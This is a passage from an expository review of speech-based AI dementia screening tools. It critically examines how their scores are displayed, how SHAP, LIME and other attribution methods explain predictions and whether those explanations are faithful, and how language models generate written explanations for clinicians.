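A percentile only ranks the patient against a comparison group, so it depends on who is in that group. If the group is unimpaired people of the patient's age, 5% of them will score above the 95th percentile however good the test is. A percentile alert, such as the one in the research system WATCH-SS, should therefore be shown with its comparison group.

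Colours are the quickest to read, but they lose the most information. If red begins at 65%, scores of 64% and 66% look different, while 66% and 95% look the same. The word "risk" can also mislead because it usually refers to the future. These models estimate whether someone is impaired now, but a physician could easily read "high risk" as a forecast that the patient will develop dementia.

The best-known evidence on how physicians handle these formats comes from outside dementia care. In *Using Natural Frequencies to Improve Diagnostic Inferences*, Hoffrage and Gigerenzer (1998) asked 48 physicians to work out the chance that a patient with a positive test had the disease. Some of the written problems gave the information as percentages and others as counts of people, like the 1,000-person example. The physicians answered correctly 10% of the time with percentages and 46% of the time with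 counts.

This is good evidence for showing counts when physicians have to combine sensitivity, specificity and prevalence themselves. It is weaker evidence for showing counts on a screen that already gives the resulting probability, because "31%" and "31 of every 100" both leave nothing to calculate. It also doesn't establish which format would lead physicians to better decisions about a patient like Ruth.

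### Lima and colleagues' traffic-light bands

Lima, Capstick and colleagues designed a colour display for a speech-based dementia model and tested its risk bands on people outside the research collections. They published the work as *Evaluating spoken language as a biomarker for automated screening of cognitive impairment* in *Communications Medicine* in December 2025, after a preprint in January.

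Lima and colleagues trained their models on 166 Cookie Theft descriptions from ADReSSo, 87 from people with a clinical diagnosis of Alzheimer's dementia and 79 from unimpaired people. Whisper transcribed the recordings, and other software computed 100 features from each transcript, including measures of vocabulary and counts of words in categories such as pronouns, fillers and words about family. A neural network using embeddings had the highest AUC in cross-validation, 0.875, but the team chose a random forest with an AUC of 0.835 because a clinician can understand its features.

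They then tested the forest on three groups without retraining it:

| Group | People | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADReSSo test set | 71 | 69.4% | 83.3% | 0.857 |
| Lu corpus, another DementiaBank collection | 54 | 80.0% | 74.1% | 0.846 |
| Retirement-home pilot | 22 | 70.0% | 52.5% | 0.654 |

These figures are less certain than the article suggests. It reports a 95% confidence interval of 66.4% to 72.5% for sensitivity on the test set. The team calculated this interval by retraining the model ten times on resampled training data, so it reflects variation in the model but not chance variation in who was included in the test set. Only 36 people in the test set were impaired, so a sensitivity of 69% is compatible with a true value from about 53% to 82%.

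The transcripts also include the examiner's words, because software could not reliably separate the two speakers. Lima and colleagues found that including these words made little difference to the features, but also that examiners spoke more to people with worse cognition. Some of the signal may therefore come from the examiner. If so, a clinic where the examiner stays silent could get different scores from the same patients.

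To set the bands, the team tried different cut-offs on the validation data in steps of ten percentage points. They looked for a pair that separated impaired from unimpaired people well while putting as few people as possible in the middle band. When two pairs did about equally well, they chose the lower one to avoid fitting the cut-offs too closely to a small dataset. The resulting bands were green for scores up to 45%, amber for scores above 45% and up to 65%, and red for higher scores. Neurologists and psychiatrists on the team helped design the system.

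When Lima and colleagues counted only the green and red results, specificity on the test set rose from 83.3% to 96.7%, while sensitivity fell slightly, to 67.6%. Specificity rose because this count left out the people with amber results, whose classifications were least certain and who still need a decision. Lima and colleagues suggest further diagnostic work for these people, which makes sense, but a clinic's workload would then depend heavily on how many patients receive amber results. The green results are more worrying, because about a third of the impaired people who received either green or red received green.

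The pilot better shows how the bands might work in practice. The 22 participants lived in retirement homes and had no dementia diagnosis. Fourteen spoke English and eight spoke Spanish. GPT-4o translated the Spanish speech before the software computed the features. The team counted 14 of the 22 participants as impaired based on their scores on the Mini-Mental State Examination (MMSE), so the pilot compares one screening test with another.

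With amber results excluded, sensitivity in the pilot was 53.0% and specificity was 73.5%. Almost half of the impaired people who got a green or red result got green. If 10% of the people who get a green or red result at a clinic are impaired, about 69% of red results would be correct on the test-set figures and about 18% on the pilot figures. The pilot is far too small to show which estimate is closer to the truth, since it had eight unimpaired people and a different result for one of them would change the specificity by more than 12 percentage points. But its participants resembled the people a screening programme would test, and Lima and colleagues think that milder impairment explains part of the drop in performance.

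They checked that the model was well calibrated before testing it, but give no calibration figure for the pilot. They also call it well calibrated because people with lower MMSE scores tended to get higher probabilities. That correlation is useful, but a badly calibrated model can show it too. In one of their examples, the model gave a person with dementia a 91% probability of impairment. If 10% of people were impaired instead of about half, the probability for the same speech would be about 50%. A score of 65%, the border between amber and red, would correspond to about 16%.

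Lima and colleagues called the 91% a "risk" in the preprint and a "probability" in the journal article. "Probability" is better, since the model had no information about anyone's future. They kept the labels of low, medium and high risk for the bands.

A second model predicted each person's MMSE score, which a physician might find more familiar than a probability. Its average error was 3.7 points on the ADReSSo test set and 3.3 points in the pilot. Lima and colleagues take the pilot result as a sign that the model works outside the clinic, but the pilot participants' scores were close together (mean 24.9, standard deviation 3.9). If those scores roughly followed a bell curve, guessing 24.9 for everyone would have given an average error of only about 3.1 points. On the test set, where scores varied much more, the model clearly did better than such a guess.

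An error of three or four points can also put a person near a boundary in the wrong category. The article counts scores above 26 as normal and scores above 20 and up to 26 as mild impairment. A person with a true score of 28 could easily be shown as a 24. If the display showed a range, such as 20 to 28, the physician could see that the estimate fits both categories.

### The speech clock

A result can also appear in years. On 30 September 2026, Hernandez and colleagues published a "speech clock" in *Science Advances*, a model that estimates a person's age from how they talk. Live Science's *Your voice may reveal how fast you're aging, new AI 'speech clock'* describes the method. Spanish-speaking adults aged 18 to 88, from five Latin American countries, completed seven tasks, such as naming animals and retelling a story. The researchers measured more than 700 features of the recordings and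 trained the model to predict each person's age. They then calculated the speech-age gap:

Speech-age gap = estimated age − actual age

If Ruth is 74 and the model estimates 82, her gap is +8 years. Researchers typically interpret a positive gap as accelerated ageing (Dolan, 2026, *Just a few minutes of speech may offer a window into brain*).

The Brighter Side of News' *Large cognitive health study links speech patterns with brain aging* reports on 2,928 people, a large sample for this field. Of these, 1,504 were cognitively healthy, 1,068 had Alzheimer's disease, 332 had frontotemporal dementia, which often affects language or behaviour first, and only 24 had MCI. Healthy people had smaller gaps than every clinical group, and people with the language-dominant forms of frontotemporal dementia had the largest. Larger gaps correlated with older-looking brain scans (0.53 for the best combined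 measure). Among people with Alzheimer's disease, the correlation between gaps and p-tau217, a blood marker of the disease, was only 0.18.

One composite model explained 44% of the variation in age, with an average error of 9.04 years, which is larger than Ruth's eight-year gap. Estimates from a model this imprecise also tend to fall too close to the average age of its training sample, so old people seem younger and young people seem older unless the researchers correct for it.

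A real difference between groups can be of little use to a physician assessing one patient. Suppose impaired people have gaps five years larger, on average, than unimpaired people, and the gaps in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 11 years, which is roughly what an average error of nine years implies. These figures are invented because the news reports don't give the average gap for each group. With about 1,500 people in each group, researchers would almost certainly detect the five-year difference. But 39% of the impaired people and 23% of the unimpaired people would have a gap of eight years or more. Among 1,000 patients at a clinic where 10% are impaired, 39 impaired people and about 210 unimpaired people would have a gap that large. A patient with such a gap would have about a 16% probability of impairment, compared with 10% before the test.

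A speech age of 82 sounds much more alarming than a rise from 10% to 16%. The study doesn't show that Ruth's brain is eight years older than she is, or that she has the dementia risk of an 82-year-old, though she might reasonably conclude either from the number. Manisha Parulekar, a memory specialist who was not involved in the study, told Live Science that severe depression, exhaustion or serious stress could make someone's speech sound older. She would not use the tool alone to diagnose dementia. The researchers also caution that the clock is not a diagnostic test, according to SciTechDaily's *Your Voice May Reveal How Fast Your Brain Is Aging*.

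The study mainly measured people at one point in time, so it can't show whether people with larger gaps go on to decline. To estimate Ruth's risk of dementia from her eight-year gap, researchers would have to record many unimpaired people, follow them for years and count how many with a similar gap develop dementia. Until then, a clinic that wants to show a speech age could put the average error next to it. Ruth's would read "82, give or take nine years".

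## Showing which features and words drove the result

A physician can't tell from a score of 75% whether the model responded to long pauses, vague words or a noisy fan. Feature attribution divides a prediction among the features or words that went into it, and the screen shows their shares in a bar chart or by colouring words in the transcript. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations), now the most used method.

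### How SHAP divides a score

SHAP uses a formula from game theory that divides winnings among players who cooperated. In SHAP, the players are the features, and the winnings are the difference between the patient's score and a baseline, the model's average score for a comparison group.

Suppose a model uses only two features, the share of time spent in pauses and the ratio of pronouns to nouns. Its baseline is 0.40, and it gives Ruth, the retired bookkeeper, a score of 0.75, so SHAP has 0.35 to divide. The software needs to know what the model would predict from each feature alone. Most models can't run with a feature missing, so the software fills the gap with values from the comparison people and averages the results. With Ruth's pauses alone the score is 0.55, and with her pronouns alone it is 0.50. (All these figures are invented.)

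Alone, the pauses add 0.15 and the pronouns add 0.10. That makes 0.25, and the other 0.10 appears only when the model has both. The credit a feature gets therefore depends on whether it enters first or last, and the Shapley formula averages over every possible order:

| Order | Pauses add | Pronouns add |
|---|---|---|
| Pauses first | 0.55 − 0.40 = 0.15 | 0.75 − 0.55 = 0.20 |
| Pronouns first | 0.75 − 0.50 = 0.25 | 0.50 − 0.40 = 0.10 |
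| Average | **0.20** | **0.15** |

The pauses receive 0.20 and the pronouns 0.15, which add up to the 0.35. For any number of features, n, the formula is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is feature i's share, S is a set of other features, |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the model's average output when given only those features. The sum runs over every possible S, including the empty set. The exclamation mark means factorial, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1, and 0! is 1. The first bracket is the proportion of orders in which exactly the features in S come before feature i. When the model has two features in total, this proportion is always one half.

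*A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (2025) sets out three conditions that, as Lundberg and Lee showed, only Shapley values satisfy together. The shares assigned to the features must add up to the model's output, a missing feature's share must be zero, and a feature's share must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes more. These conditions make the division fair in that sense, but don't guarantee that it is useful to a physician.

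The number of possible sets doubles with each feature. Two features need four calculations, but the 100 features in Lima and colleagues' random forest would need more than 10³⁰, so software has to take shortcuts. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) explains that the general-purpose version, Kernel SHAP, assumes that features are independent, which speech features often are not. If the software combines Ruth's pause share of, say, 60% with another person's speech rate of 150 words a minute, the combination describes someone who talks at 375 words a minute whenever she isn't pausing. Nobody in the training data spoke like that, so the model's output for that combination may mean little. A separate version, Tree SHAP, is faster for random forests and similar models.

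*Interpretable machine learning for dementia* (Martin, Townend and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes models whose workings a user can trace directly from those that need a separate method applied after training. Simple models such as logistic regression are in the first group. In logistic regression, the developer can calculate each feature's share of the total z exactly, rather than estimating it, by multiplying the feature's weight by the difference between the patient's value and the average value.

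### From shares to a bar chart

A common display, the waterfall plot, starts at the baseline and adds one bar for each feature until it reaches the patient's score. In this version, each block stands for 0.05:

```
Baseline    0.40  ████████
Pauses     +0.20          ████
Pronouns   +0.15              ███
Score       0.75  ███████████████
```

A feature that lowered the score would get a bar pointing the other way, usually in another colour. With 100 features, the display typically shows the few that changed the score most and adds up the rest in a single bar.

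The size of the bars depends on the comparison group as well as on the patient. If the developer replaced a mixed comparison group with unimpaired people only, the baseline would probably fall and the bars would grow, although neither Ruth's speech nor the model had changed. Few physicians could tell from the chart alone whom she was being compared with.

Adjusting the score for a clinic where 10% of patients are impaired creates another difficulty, because it turns a score of 75% into a probability of 25%. A screen that shows 25% beside bars adding up to 75% will confuse anyone who checks the sum. The developer can avoid this by dividing z, rather than the probability, among the features, because the adjustment then changes the baseline but not the bars. But a bar of "+0.9" on that scale means little to most physicians.

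Some bar charts show how much each feature affects the model's scores across many people, rather than in one patient. To make one, the developer takes the size of each feature's SHAP value, ignoring its direction, and averages it over the group. Pauses may top this chart even if they played no part in Ruth's score. A physician discussing a result with a patient needs an explanation of that patient's score. Of the thirteen studies that Shankar and colleagues reviewed, eleven gave group-level explanations and eight gave individual ones.

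### From word values to highlighted text

When a model reads the transcript itself, each word can be a feature. The software masks words in different combinations, records how the score changes, and gives each word a positive or negative value. The display then colours the words according to their values. In this invented example, bold marks words that raised the score and italics mark a word that lowered it:

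> He's up on the, the **thing** there, and he's getting **those**, and the *water's* going all over.

Suppose "thing" received +0.09, "those" +0.06 and "water's" −0.04, with every other word close to zero. The developer has to decide how large a value must be for a word to be coloured. Many displays also assign the darkest shade to the largest value in the transcript, so some word is always shown in that shade, even if no word made much difference.

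Models such as BERT split less common words into pieces and give each piece its own value. *From Black-Box to Clinical Insight* (2026) combines these into one value for each word before a language model turns them into a written explanation. Without this step, the display can show one part of a word counting towards dementia and another part counting against it. In Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde's analysis of 48 picture descriptions, the piece "ing" had the second-highest average value towards dementia and the piece "flow" had the largest against it. Each piece appeared in 18 transcripts, so most occurrences probably come from the word "overflowing", which describes the sink in the Cookie Theft picture.

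### LIME, attention maps and Integrated Gradients

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) explains a single result by fitting a simple model that approximates how the complicated one behaves around that case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to work with any classifier. For a transcript, the software deletes words at random to make thousands of altered versions (5,000 in the dementia studies that Shankar and colleagues reviewed) and records the score for each. It then finds the weighted sum of words that best predicts those scores and uses the weights to highlight words in the transcript. Its main weakness is that the sampling is random, so running LIME twice on the same transcript can produce different highlights. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examines this and other sources of uncertainty. Shankar and colleagues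 also found that LIME's explanations were inconsistent for similar patients.

Attention maps use numbers that the model has already calculated. A transformer such as BERT processes each word in relation to the others, and its attention weights determine how much each of the others counts. A display can shade the words with the largest weights with almost no extra computation. But the standard BERT model has 144 sets of these weights, and the display's designers have to choose among them or combine them. The weights also don't show whether a heavily shaded word counted for or against impairment. Ebraheem and colleagues cite several studies in which attention weights agreed poorly with other measures of what influenced the model's output.

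Integrated Gradients starts from a blank version of the input and moves towards the real one in small steps. At each step it measures how sensitive the score is to each word, then adds up the results. It uses no random sampling, so the same model and transcript always give the same result. However, the result depends on the developer's choice of blank, and the intermediate steps are mixtures of a blank and a word that no speaker could produce. The method also needs a model whose output changes smoothly, which rules out random forests.

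### Thirteen speech studies with explanations

In the systematic review that Shankar and colleagues published in November 2025, eleven of the thirteen studies presented their explanations visually. Bar charts of feature importance were the most common format, followed by SHAP summary plots (seven studies), which show SHAP values for many people at once. Four studies used heat maps, and two had interactive dashboards. Four gave explanations in words, and three combined words with pictures.

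Few research teams checked whether the explanations were dependable. Three studies used cross-validation to measure stability, which is how far an explanation stays the same when something that should not matter changes. For example, a developer might divide the recordings into ten parts, train the model ten times, leaving out a different part each time, and compare how the resulting models rank the features by importance. Identical rankings would give a correlation of 1. The studies found correlations of 0.65 to 0.82.

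These correlations are less reassuring because any two models trained this way share about 89% of their training data. Models trained at different clinics would have much less in common. Correlations in this range also allow features to change rank. After a software update, the top feature on a physician's chart could change from pauses to pronouns even though the patient's speech and score had stayed the same.

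Only one of the thirteen studies tested faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model used. The review rates SHAP as the best suited to clinics because it can explain both the model overall and its result for an individual patient in terms of familiar features such as pauses and vocabulary. That rating is reasonable given how the method works, but it isn't based on tests of clinicians using SHAP.

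According to the review's assessment of readiness for clinical use, twelve of the thirteen studies did not involve clinicians or patients in designing or evaluating the system, and none supplied training material. Only two studies scored 3 or more out of 5 for readiness. In one, by Jang and colleagues, more than 90% of 127 participants were satisfied with the system. This is weak evidence that the explanations worked, because people can be satisfied with a chart they have misread. In the other, by Ntampakis and colleagues, medical professionals rated the explanations 3.96 out of 5 for interpretability and 3.85 for clinical relevance. That system's explanations are in words, so the ratings can't be applied to bar charts. The review's text presents these ratings as averages from "studies", but in its table they come from this study alone.

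Several of its other counts disagree:

| | One count | Another count |
|---|---|---|
| Studies using SHAP | 7 | 8 |
| Different people in all the studies | About 2,800 | About 2,500 |
| Studies that formally evaluated their explanations | 5 | 4 |
| Studies that involved end users | 1 | 3 |

The table of individual studies lists eight that used SHAP. These discrepancies make the exact figures somewhat uncertain, but they don't change the general finding that few teams tested their explanations and even fewer showed them to clinicians.

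Shankar and colleagues also found that many studies identified the same signs, such as longer pauses and more pronouns, and they take this as evidence that the signs are genuine. But many of the studies used the same ADReSS or ADReSSo recordings, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the recordings were different.

### Testing whether the highlighted words matter

Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde carried out a much closer test in August 2026. They studied the three BERT-based classifiers whose calibration errors were all about 0.17. The main one places the transcript inside a short text that ends by stating the patient's diagnosis, with the diagnosis left blank, and compares how well "healthy" and words such as "dementia" and "disordered" fit the gap. The two baselines use an ordinary classifier instead, one on the transcript alone and the other on the transcript inside the same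 text.

Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde trained all three models on data from 105 people in a collection of health interviews and 108 people in the ADReSS training set. They trained each model five times from different random starting points and tested it each time on the 48 ADReSS test transcripts. The fill-in-the-blank model was right in 199 of its 240 decisions and each baseline in 194, an average difference of one person per test.

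They then used Integrated Gradients to find which words counted towards dementia in the fill-in-the-blank model. To avoid reading too much into rare words, they kept only those that occurred at least ten times and in an average of at least five transcripts. These had the largest average values:

| Direction | Words |
|---|---|
| Towards dementia | reach, out, something, anything, cookies, quiet, well, nice, no, by |
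| Away from dementia | okay, lid, guess, cabinets, curtains, laughing, washing, uh, off, XX |

Most of these words name things in the picture or are common in any conversation, and "XX" is left over from transcription. "Something" and "anything" might reflect the vague language of dementia. "Cookies" is harder to explain, since a speaker who mentions the cookies has noticed one of the main things in the scene. "Uh" moved the prediction away from dementia, although earlier research links such fillers to cognitive impairment. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde warn against reading the value for "uh" as evidence that a patient is healthy.

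The values also varied between the five training runs. "Okay" had by far the largest average in magnitude, −0.52, but its standard deviation was 0.37. "Cookies" had an average of +0.11 and a standard deviation of 0.19, so its value was probably negative in some runs.

As a check, they applied a version of SHAP to the same 48 transcripts. It picked out similar kinds of words to Integrated Gradients, but the two methods often differed on whether a word counted for or against dementia. They gave the same direction for 11 of the 20 words in the table, and about 10 would match by chance. SHAP counted "cookies" against dementia, and it gave opposite directions to "reach" and "reaching" and to "dry" and "drying". Some of the disagreement may come from the training rather than the methods, because the Integrated Gradients values were averaged over all five trained versions of the model, while the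 SHAP values came from one. A clinic would also have only one version.

To test faithfulness, they changed the transcripts and watched the predicted probability of dementia. The deletion test masks the words with the highest values towards dementia. If the model relied on those words, the probability should fall:

Deletion effect = original probability − probability with the words masked

The insertion test starts from a masked transcript and restores the words. The probability should then rise:

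Insertion effect = probability with the words restored − probability at the start

Faithful highlights should give positive numbers in both tests. The table shows the average effects in percentage points when the test covered the top 5%, 20% or 50% of words:

| Model | Test | 5% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fill-in-the-blank | Deletion | 0.8 | 0.6 | −3.2 |
| | Insertion | −1.9 | −3.5 | −9.2 |
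| Transcript-only baseline | Deletion | 2.6 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| | Insertion | 3.7 | 8.1 | 12.2 |
| Baseline with the added text | Deletion | 3.0 | 4.3 | 2.6 |
| | Insertion | 2.8 | 7.9 | 12.3 |

Restoring the words highlighted as signs of dementia made the fill-in-the-blank model predict dementia less strongly. A physician who used those words to understand the score would have been misled. The highlights for both baselines did better. Their results were positive throughout, and the effect of restoring words grew as more were restored.

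The baselines' deletion results are still weak. Masking the top fifth of the words lowered the transcript-only model's probability by 1.4 points on average, with a standard deviation of 3.3 points across training runs. This may be partly because a transcript often contains the same kind of evidence more than once. If a patient uses ten vague words and the software masks five, the model can still use the other five. Masking the same number of random words would help show how much the choice of words mattered.

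The fill-in-the-blank model had nevertheless learned something about the diagnosis. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde trained a simple classifier on the model's internal values at the blank, and it identified the diagnosis with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of 0.80, compared with 0.47 when the diagnoses were shuffled. But the highlights did not show which words this information came from. The added text alone doesn't explain this failure, since the baseline with the same text did not fail in this way. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde suggest that the model may combine the transcript, the added text and the possible answers in ways that no list of words can show.

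The researchers tested one pair of datasets and one wording of the added text, and they don't claim that the results hold for speech-based dementia detection in general. Masking half of a transcript produces text unlike anything in the training data, so the 50% results may partly reflect the model's reaction to unfamiliar input. Their conclusion that a physician should not treat this model's highlights as clinical reasons is better supported, because the problem was already visible at 5% and 20% masking.

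### Plausible explanations and faithful ones

An explanation is plausible if it makes sense to a clinician, and faithful if it reflects what the model used. Suppose the software highlights "thing" and "those" in a patient's transcript. This would convince any clinician who knows about word-finding difficulty in dementia. But the model may have given the high score because the description was short, and the explanation method may have divided the score among whichever words were there. Someone could test this by replacing "thing" with "stool" and "those" with "cookies". If the score didn't change, the highlights would be plausible but unfaithful.

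A highlight can look odd to a clinician and still accurately show what the model learned. For example, a model might learn to treat "uh" as a sign of health because the unimpaired people in a small training set happened to say it more. The clinician would be right to find this odd, and if the developers removed the highlight to make the display look more sensible, they would hide a real fault in the model.

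Most researchers have checked only whether their explanations are plausible, or have not checked them at all. Ebraheem and colleagues reviewed 30 studies that used deep learning on clinical recordings of speech and voice. Ten judged their explanations only by comparing them with existing knowledge, and another twelve reported explanations without even that comparison. None reported a formal assessment by clinicians. The reviewers warn that relying on existing knowledge to judge explanations invites confirmation bias, because people accept an explanation that fits what they already believe without examining it further.

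Martin and colleagues reviewed 92 studies of interpretable models for dementia, many of which used brain scans, and want clinicians to help validate explanations. Clinicians can identify highlights that make no medical sense, but they cannot tell from the display whether the model used a highlighted word. Their review would therefore have to accompany tests like deletion and insertion.

Even a plausible and faithful explanation may give a physician little information. *Enhancing SHAP Explainability for Diagnostic and Prognostic ML Models in Alzheimer Disease* (2026) describes models that use clinical records instead of speech. In one of them, the features with the highest SHAP values included the Clinical Dementia Rating, a clinician's judgement of how severe the dementia is. The chart for such a model would mostly show the physician that another clinician already thought the patient was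 impaired.

### Why an attribution is neither a cause nor a symptom

Ruth's bar of +0.20 for pauses shows how they contributed to the model's score. It doesn't mean that pausing harms her memory or that practising speaking without pauses would make her healthier. Such practice could lower her score without changing her brain.

The size of the bar also depends on the other features, so Ruth's 0.20 for pauses does not measure how severe her pausing is. In the two-feature example, her pauses added 0.15 when the model did not have her pronoun use and 0.25 when it did. If Ruth had used pronouns at the average rate, the same pauses would have received about 0.15 instead of 0.20. A physician comparing the bars from two visits could therefore think that her pausing had improved when only her choice of words had changed.

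An attribution can also show accurately how the model used a feature when the feature's value is wrong for the patient. If speech recognition drops a pronoun, a ratio calculated from the pronoun count will be wrong. The chart will still correctly show how the model used that ratio, and a more accurate attribution method would not reveal the mistake.

The same caution applies to bars that lower the score. A bar of −0.05 for vocabulary means that the patient's vocabulary lowered the model's score. It doesn't show that a rich vocabulary is protecting her from dementia, and a retired teacher with early dementia could easily have the same bar.

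### Finding models that rely on irrelevant cues

The best argument for these displays is that they can reveal when a model gets the right answers for the wrong reasons. *A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023) gives an example from outside medicine. A random forest sorted online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 92.4% accuracy. LIME showed that the model relied on a quirk of that collection that made the task much easier than it would be elsewhere. The accuracy figure did not reveal this, and reading the posts probably would not have either.

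Jouaiti and Ma trained a model to detect dysarthria, a disorder of the muscles used in speaking, on recordings of only 15 speakers. SHAP-style values showed that the most important features were measures of loudness, which depend on the microphone's position and settings as well as on the speaker. After they evened out the volume of the recordings, the model relied mainly on the variation in two other features, a resonance that helps distinguish vowels and a spectral coefficient. The F1 score was 0.82 before and 0.83 after, so anyone looking only at the score would have missed the change.

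The loudness result suggested a problem but didn't prove one, because dysarthria can itself make speech too loud or too quiet. Jouaiti and Ma could investigate further only because loudness is something a person can understand and alter. An attribution chart would have helped much less with the faulty model that Liu and colleagues trained on the Pitt recordings, because it would only have ranked unnamed numbers. Their test on the silences exposed the problem.

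Developers are better placed than physicians to use attribution in this way. A developer can compare hundreds of charts, notice that loudness is near the top of most of them, and then change the recordings to see how the model's output changes. A physician, who sees one chart at a time, might play back a long pause and discount it for that patient, but she could not learn from a single chart that all the patients in the training data sat further from the microphone than the controls. Experiments on how clinicians react to SHAP charts can't show whether a model has learned the wrong thing either, because a clinician may read a chart correctly even when it has.

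## Written explanations generated by language models

A physician who sees a bar of +0.20 for pauses must still work out what it means for her patient. A language model can turn these numbers into sentences such as "The speaker often used vague words like 'something' and left it unclear who she was talking about." Three research teams have built systems that do this for speech-based dementia screening and asked clinicians to judge the text. Two of the systems give the language model the classifier's prediction and prompt it to explain it. The third was trained on explanations that another model generated after being given the correct label.

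### A report built from word values and language features

In *From Black-Box to Clinical Insight*, Haghbin, Rashidi and colleagues explain the results of SpeechCARE, a screening model that combines a person's words, the sound of their voice and their age group. The recordings came from 2,058 speakers of English, Spanish or Mandarin and lasted at most 30 seconds. SpeechCARE classifies people as unimpaired, having MCI or having Alzheimer's disease, with an AUC of 0.87 on the test set.

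LLaMA-3.1-70B-Instruct, a language model from Meta, writes the explanation in four stages:

1. It receives the SHAP value of each word and assigns the important words to six categories: variety of vocabulary, complexity of grammar, hesitation and repetition, coherence, spatial reasoning, and executive function (planning and organising).
2. It receives measured features, such as the type-token ratio and the pronoun-to-noun ratio, with their definitions and sometimes a reference range, and interprets them.
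3. It compares the two interpretations and merges them.
4. It picks the four most diagnostic categories and writes short bullet points about each.

The transcript and SpeechCARE's prediction are part of the prompt at every stage.

The report for one unimpaired speaker cited "curtains" and "apron" as evidence of a rich vocabulary, and "You can see the outside of the home through the window" as evidence of intact spatial reasoning. For a speaker with Alzheimer's disease, the highlighted words included "something" and "what's he getting down?", and the report listed problems with vocabulary, coherence, executive function and spatial reasoning. Half a minute of speech is limited evidence of problems with the last two, which clinicians usually test with other tasks, such as drawing a clock. Because the final stage always picks four categories, a report can list four problems even when the evidence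 supports only one.

The report also mixes facts about the model with facts about the patient. The SHAP values estimate how much each word affected the prediction. The features in the second stage did not directly affect it, because SpeechCARE processes the words and the sound as embeddings and does not take a type-token ratio as input. If the report mentions a patient's low ratio, it may be describing her speech accurately even though the ratio is irrelevant to her score. If the SHAP values are unfaithful, as Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde found for the highlights of one BERT-based model, the language model will still turn them into fluent sentences.

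The report also explains only the words SpeechCARE uses, not the sound embeddings or the patient's age group. If SpeechCARE gave a high score largely because a patient was over 80, her physician would read four bullet points about her language and nothing about her age. Haghbin and colleagues want to extend the explanations to sound. They also corrected faulty transcripts by hand, so we can learn little from their results about reports written from uncorrected ASR output.

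Two primary care physicians independently reviewed the reports for 70 English speakers, without seeing the predictions, the diagnoses or each other's ratings. They agreed on 98% of cases, with a kappa of 0.85. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The article does not state what question the physicians answered, but they probably judged whether each report fitted the speaker and nearly always decided that it did. Their 98% observed agreement and kappa of 0.85 imply chance agreement of about 87%. If they were choosing between two answers, chance agreement would be that high only if both favoured the same answer, each giving it for roughly 93% of the reports. It would have been much lower if they had been diagnosing the speakers, because the team had balanced the speakers across the diagnostic groups.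 The 98% therefore does not measure diagnostic accuracy.

All 70 cases were drawn from those that SpeechCARE had classified correctly, so the physicians never saw how the language model explains a wrong prediction, which is when a physician most needs a helpful explanation. The physicians were not shown the predictions, but a report listing four language problems makes the prediction obvious.

Five other clinicians, three in primary care and two neurologists, tried the interface while describing their thoughts aloud. They gave it 82 out of 100 on the System Usability Scale, a questionnaire about how easy a system is to learn and use, and found that the summaries offered evidence they could act on. This is encouraging for clinics with little time for training, but ease of use does not show that a report is accurate.

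### A speech model that classifies and explains together

Cui and colleagues trained one model both to classify a recording and to write the explanation. They built it on Kimi-Audio, a language model that accepts sound directly. One part of the network outputs a probability for each diagnostic group and another writes the text, both using the same internal representation of the speech. The probabilities are not computed from the text, and nothing in the design guarantees that the text gives the reasons for them.

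The model learned to write explanations from 1,393 examples, all written by Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash. For each example, Gemini received the recording, a description of the task, a list of typical signs of Alzheimer's disease in speech, and the correct label for the speaker. It was prompted to explain step by step why the speaker belonged in that group, and it then cut its explanation down to the two or three most important points.

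Cui and colleagues also tested how well Gemini could classify the same kinds of recording without being given the label. The table compares Gemini with their own model on the two Chinese datasets, where both models had to choose among three groups. One dataset, NCMMSC-AD, already existed. The team recorded the other, PUTH-AD, with 166 participants, using a phone app at two Beijing hospitals and in community facilities. The PUTH-AD labels come from scores on two screening tests, not from full diagnoses.

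| Recordings | Gemini without the label | Cui and colleagues' model |
|---|---|---|
| NCMMSC-AD, mixed tasks | 39% | 86% |
| PUTH-AD, naming animals | 27% | 55% |
| PUTH-AD, picture of a New Year dinner | 38% | 51% |
| PUTH-AD, Cookie Theft picture | 38% | 55% |
| PUTH-AD, talking about one's own life | 46% | 64% |

Gemini's accuracy was often close to the 33% expected from guessing at random among three groups. It had only six labelled examples and could answer only with a label, so it might have done better if it could reason first.

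When Gemini had the label, neurologists rated its explanations an average of 4.56 out of 5 for clinical relevance and 4.70 for support from the recording, and changed little when asked to correct them. But Gemini usually could not identify the right group from a recording, so a convincing explanation is poor evidence that the model could have reached the diagnosis itself.

The five neurologists, all from Peking University Third Hospital, rated the trained model's explanations for 327 recordings in the same way. They could play the recording, read the transcript and see any picture the speaker had described. They rated relevance by whether the explanation identified features of speech associated with cognitive decline. The other rating measured whether the explanation's statements matched the recording. Cui and colleagues call this "evidence faithfulness", but it doesn't measure whether the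 statements reflect what the model used. The averages were 4.36 for relevance and 4.71 for matching the recording. Only one neurologist rated each explanation, so the study can't show whether another would have agreed.

These ratings are much better than the model's accuracy on the PUTH-AD recordings, which was between 51% and 64%. The version the neurologists evaluated, which was trained on several datasets together, was about as accurate. Across all the datasets, it correctly classified 88% of unimpaired people but a smaller share of those with MCI or dementia. When it misses an impaired person, the physician may receive a reassuring result and a well-written explanation of why the patient's speech seems healthy.

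OPPO, a phone maker, helped fund the study and took part in its design, and three of the authors work for its research institute.

### Explanations of wrong classifications

The neurologists gave lower relevance ratings to explanations of wrong classifications than to explanations of correct ones. The article plots this gap but does not state its size in the text. Cui and colleagues suggest that clinicians could treat a weak explanation as a reason to look more closely at the result. The gap is the best evidence from the three systems that written explanations might help someone catch an error.

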